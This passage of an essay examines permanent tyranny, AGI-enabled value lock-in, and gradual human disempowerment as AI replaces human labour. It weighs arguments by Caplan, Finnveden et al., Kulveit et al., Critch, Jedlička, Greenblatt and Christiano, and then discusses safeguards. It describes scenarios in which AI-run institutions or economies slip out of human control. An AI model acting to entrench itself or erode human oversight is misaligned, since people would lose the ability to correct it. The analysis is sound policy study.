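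Uncertainty about the annual chance that an arrangement will end also raises its expected duration. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%. The expected duration is the average of 20 years and 200 years, which is 110 years, not the roughly 36 years implied by the average chance of 2.75%. For the same reason, permanent outcomes dominate the expected duration. A 1% chance that a tyranny will last a million years adds 10,000 years to its expected duration, so nothing else in the table matters much.

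Some harms can't be measured by adding up how bad each year was. The Khmer Rouge were in power for less than four years and killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people. Even a very high number for those years would leave out the harm that continued after the regime fell, because the deaths were permanent. Extinction is even harder to count this way, since it leaves nobody to suffer in later years but destroys everything those years might have held.

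Some philosophers also reject adding up small harms to many people to outweigh a large harm to one. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought we should free him however many millions are watching, because no viewer's loss comes close to his. On this view, the harm to families who can't get a loan doesn't outweigh the harm to one man in the mayor's prison, however many families there are. That seems right for a missed football match, but it is less convincing when the smaller harm is a lifetime of poverty, which each family could fairly compare with a spell in prison.

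### Could a tyranny last for ever?

Bryan Caplan, an American economist, argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that technology could remove the weaknesses that ended past totalitarian regimes, which tried to control nearly every part of life. War destroyed Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and China moved away from totalitarianism mainly because new leaders came to power who no longer wanted it. These leaders could also see that freer countries were richer. Medicine that greatly extended life could delay the succession of new leaders, and better ways of reading or predicting people's thoughts could keep doubters out of high office. Under a world government, leaders would have no freer country to compare with their own. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand more.

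The findings on dictators' deaths fit his argument better than they may seem to. Succession rarely ends a regime, but milder government often follows, as it did after Stalin and Mao. A ruler who never died would remove that chance of relief even if he did not make his regime more stable.

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue the same aims for millions of years or longer, provided that no outside power was strong enough to stop it. AGI means AI that can do essentially everything human minds can do. A human institution's aims change because its members die and their successors understand its purpose differently. An AI-run institution could store a detailed record of its founders' values in many places and use error correction to repair any damage. If its officials disagreed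 about what the founders meant, they could consult an AI that thinks as the founders did. They could also test new AI systems before trusting them with power.

This is a claim about what would be possible, and it assumes that people learn to build AI systems that reliably hold the values they are given. A dictator whose systems only seemed loyal would lock in something other than his own values. Any dictator would also first have to defeat or win over every serious rival.

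The argument applies to institutions as well as tyrants. The founders could also lock in a constitution, a set of property rights or the lenders' scoring rule, and then die. After a thousand years, nobody alive would have chosen the rule or be able to change it, and there might be no human giving orders. An institution that someone deliberately created would have become rule by nobody, except that it would still have the means to defend itself.

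### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could permanently lose control of their societies without anybody planning it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures at present serve people's wishes fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems can't run without their work and thought.
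3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads. For example, companies that grow rich through automation can use their money to change the law in their favour.
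6. If all of them drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the influence that people have without trying. Wages account for around 60% of US national income, and consumer spending for around 70%. Shops stock what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. Governments have a similar reason to care about their citizens, because they have needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, citing the historian Charles Tilly, think this need did much to make states more responsive.

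This dependence on people has also limited how bad things could get. A government that starved its people eventually ran out of workers and soldiers, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If machines can do the work and spread the ideas, neither limit holds, and this applies to a dictator as much as to a market.

People can lose control of the economy without any firm intending it. A company whose managers insist on checking every decision will be slower than one that leaves decisions to AI, and may go out of business. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to automate. In the milder outcome, people are well off but have hardly any say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

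The people whom an arrangement favours today could lose as well. Suppose the twelve lenders replace their loan officers with AI, then their managers, and finally, under pressure from competitors, the directors who were meant to supervise the rest. The scoring rule still favours the best borrowers, but these are now all businesses run by AI, which repay on time and need a hundred loans a day. Lending to a family for a new shop front is hardly worth the trouble, so the forty families no longer get loans either, even though their records are still excellent.

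Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the *TASRA* taxonomy, had told a similar story in a 2021 post on LessWrong. He called its driving force a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that would carry on in much the same way if different people or companies were taking part. In his story, automated companies trade more and more with each other until they use up things people need to survive, such as drinking water and farmland. Replacing one company's board wouldn't help, because the others would take over its business. Critch thought researchers paid too much attention to which AI system might misbehave and too little to such processes.

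None of this has happened yet. It is fairly clear that governments and firms have needed people and that this gave people influence, but much less clear that they would stop serving people they no longer needed. Rich countries, for example, spend a great deal on pensioners, who no longer work, although pensioners do vote and have worked in the past.

### Conflict, correction and ownership

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat society as a passive victim of technology. He argues that they include plenty of feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it, and that they show society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although real societies are full of conflict and people often organise against changes they dislike.

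Jedlička also thinks that people will respond to what they believe about AI, whatever its actual effects. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, widespread fear of losing all influence could cause strikes, new political parties or bans long before AI could take that influence away. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", after the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI progress escapes human control. He thinks that expecting the technological singularity could cause more disruption than its arrival.

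Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but the charge that Kulveit and colleagues leave out corrective feedback isn't quite fair. They discuss boycotts, strikes, elections and the tendency of ruinous ideas to destroy the groups that hold them, and they argue that AI would weaken each of these. They also consider whether people would notice the decline and coordinate to stop it. They reply that people would try to use the state to protect their economic position while companies were using theirs to influence the state. The disagreement is therefore about timing. A general strike works while employers still need workers, and Jedlička expects people to act early enough. Conflict can also end badly, because a frightened public might support a leader who promises to deal with the machines and then keeps his emergency powers.

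Other critics think the danger comes from particular people. When the paper appeared on LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented that he doubted this kind of failure would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. He worried that some people would use AI to gain far more power than others, but considered that a different problem with different remedies. The argument is that owners of obedient AI systems would ask them for advice, notice that they were losing control and tell the systems to prevent it.

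The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued in reply to Critch that people who spend part of their income while their competitors reinvest everything will fall behind, but slowly. If one group reinvests 95% of its income while the rest of the economy reinvests 99%, the group's share falls by only about a third by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, and the group is vastly richer than when it started. This works only for groups that already own property, not for families with only their labour to sell, and only if the law continues to protect that property.

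Jan Kulveit answered critics in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He wrote that people discussing the problem tend to shift it from one part of society to another. When asked how people will earn a living, they say the state will redistribute wealth. When asked why the state would do that, they point to voters or culture, and assume each of these will go on working normally while the others change. He was also sceptical of leaving the problem for future AI to solve.

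That is a good reply to people who assume that property rights and elections will last without anyone protecting them. It doesn't fully answer Greenblatt, because owners with obedient and very capable AI would have the motive and the means to protect their own position. The worry about power concentrating in a few hands therefore seems more robust, because it requires only that AI replaces labour and obeys its owners. The complete loss of human influence also requires that even the most powerful owners fail to act in their own interest. For a family with no shares and no work to withhold, though, the two outcomes might look much the same for a long time.

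### How each turns into the other

Dependence on an impersonal system can make it easier for someone to seize power later. Suppose the twelve lenders all buy their scores from one company because its scores are the most accurate. Nobody has seized anything, and loans go to the same families as before. But whoever gains control of that company can now cut off any household in town from credit, which would previously have required winning over all twelve lenders. Modern states could make the same mistake on a larger scale by automating the jobs of soldiers and clerks who might refuse to take part in a coup. If these states have also become less dependent on their citizens' work, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the citizens will have little to bargain with when somebody takes over.

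Change in the other direction often begins with a ruler who wants to be less visible. Geddes and colleagues note that many autocracies hide their real rules behind formal democratic institutions, so the dataset has to rely on informal rules as well. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president in 2019 after 29 years but kept exercising power as chairman of the security council. A scoring formula would give the mayor similar cover. Procedure can also work against the ruler who hides behind it. When protests broke out in January 2022, Nazarbayev's chosen successor used the powers of the presidency to remove him as chairman.

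A regime can also become impersonal simply by lasting. In a one-party state with an orderly succession, officials keep their privileges whoever is in charge, so they have reasons to maintain the system even if they aren't loyal to any leader. This may be why so few institutionalised dictatorships collapsed when the ruler died. The rulers of such a regime still give orders, but replacing them changes less and less. An opponent who wants more than a new leader has to deal with thousands of people who each benefit a little from the current system.

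### Safeguards that help against both, and some that don't

Some safeguards work whether or not anyone is in charge. One is to keep the ability to do without a system, for example by requiring lenders or ministries to employ staff who could take over from the software. A usurper who captured the software would then control less, and a legislature that disliked its results could switch it off without stopping lending. Keeping these staff is expensive and puts an organization at a disadvantage against competitors who don't, so the law probably has to require it of everyone.

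Disclosure of ownership also helps in both cases. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recommend tracing the assets of Russia's oligarchs and making financial and property markets more transparent, because corrupt networks help authoritarian rule survive the ruler's departure. Tenants could use the same kind of information to find out whether the eleven companies that raised their rents belonged to one man. If the companies belonged to eleven unconnected people, the tenants would at least know that the problem was the market. Independent audits and a free press help too, as long as someone can act on what they find.

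Term limits, by contrast, restrain individual leaders without changing the system they work in. They are more effective than their reputation suggests. According to research by Kristin McKie that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite, about a third of the leaders who reached the end of their last permitted term between 1975 and 2018 tried to stay on, and about half of those failed, so only about one in six succeeded. But a new minister every four years will face the same investors and forecasts as the last one, and will have had less time to learn how to deal with them.

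Other safeguards, such as the veto players that can stop both mayors and reformers, reduce one danger but increase the other. A regulator strong enough to overrule all twelve lenders can open up lending, but it would also be the first office a would-be mayor tried to capture. Short terms for its members, published decisions and appeals to a court would reduce that risk, though each also gives the lenders another chance to delay reform.

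The most difficult trade-off concerns competition. If many companies and countries have powerful AI, none of them can easily dominate the rest, so spreading the technology widely is a natural defence against a coup. But competition also pushes each of them to hand over more decisions to machines. To stop that, they would all have to slow down together, and somebody would have to enforce the agreement. Caplan feared that people would accept a world government to prevent some other catastrophe and end up with a tyranny that nobody outside could oppose. An agreement between governments that can inspect one another and withdraw would be weaker and slower than a single authority, and some of them would probably cheat, but people would still have other countries to flee to if one government became a dictatorship.
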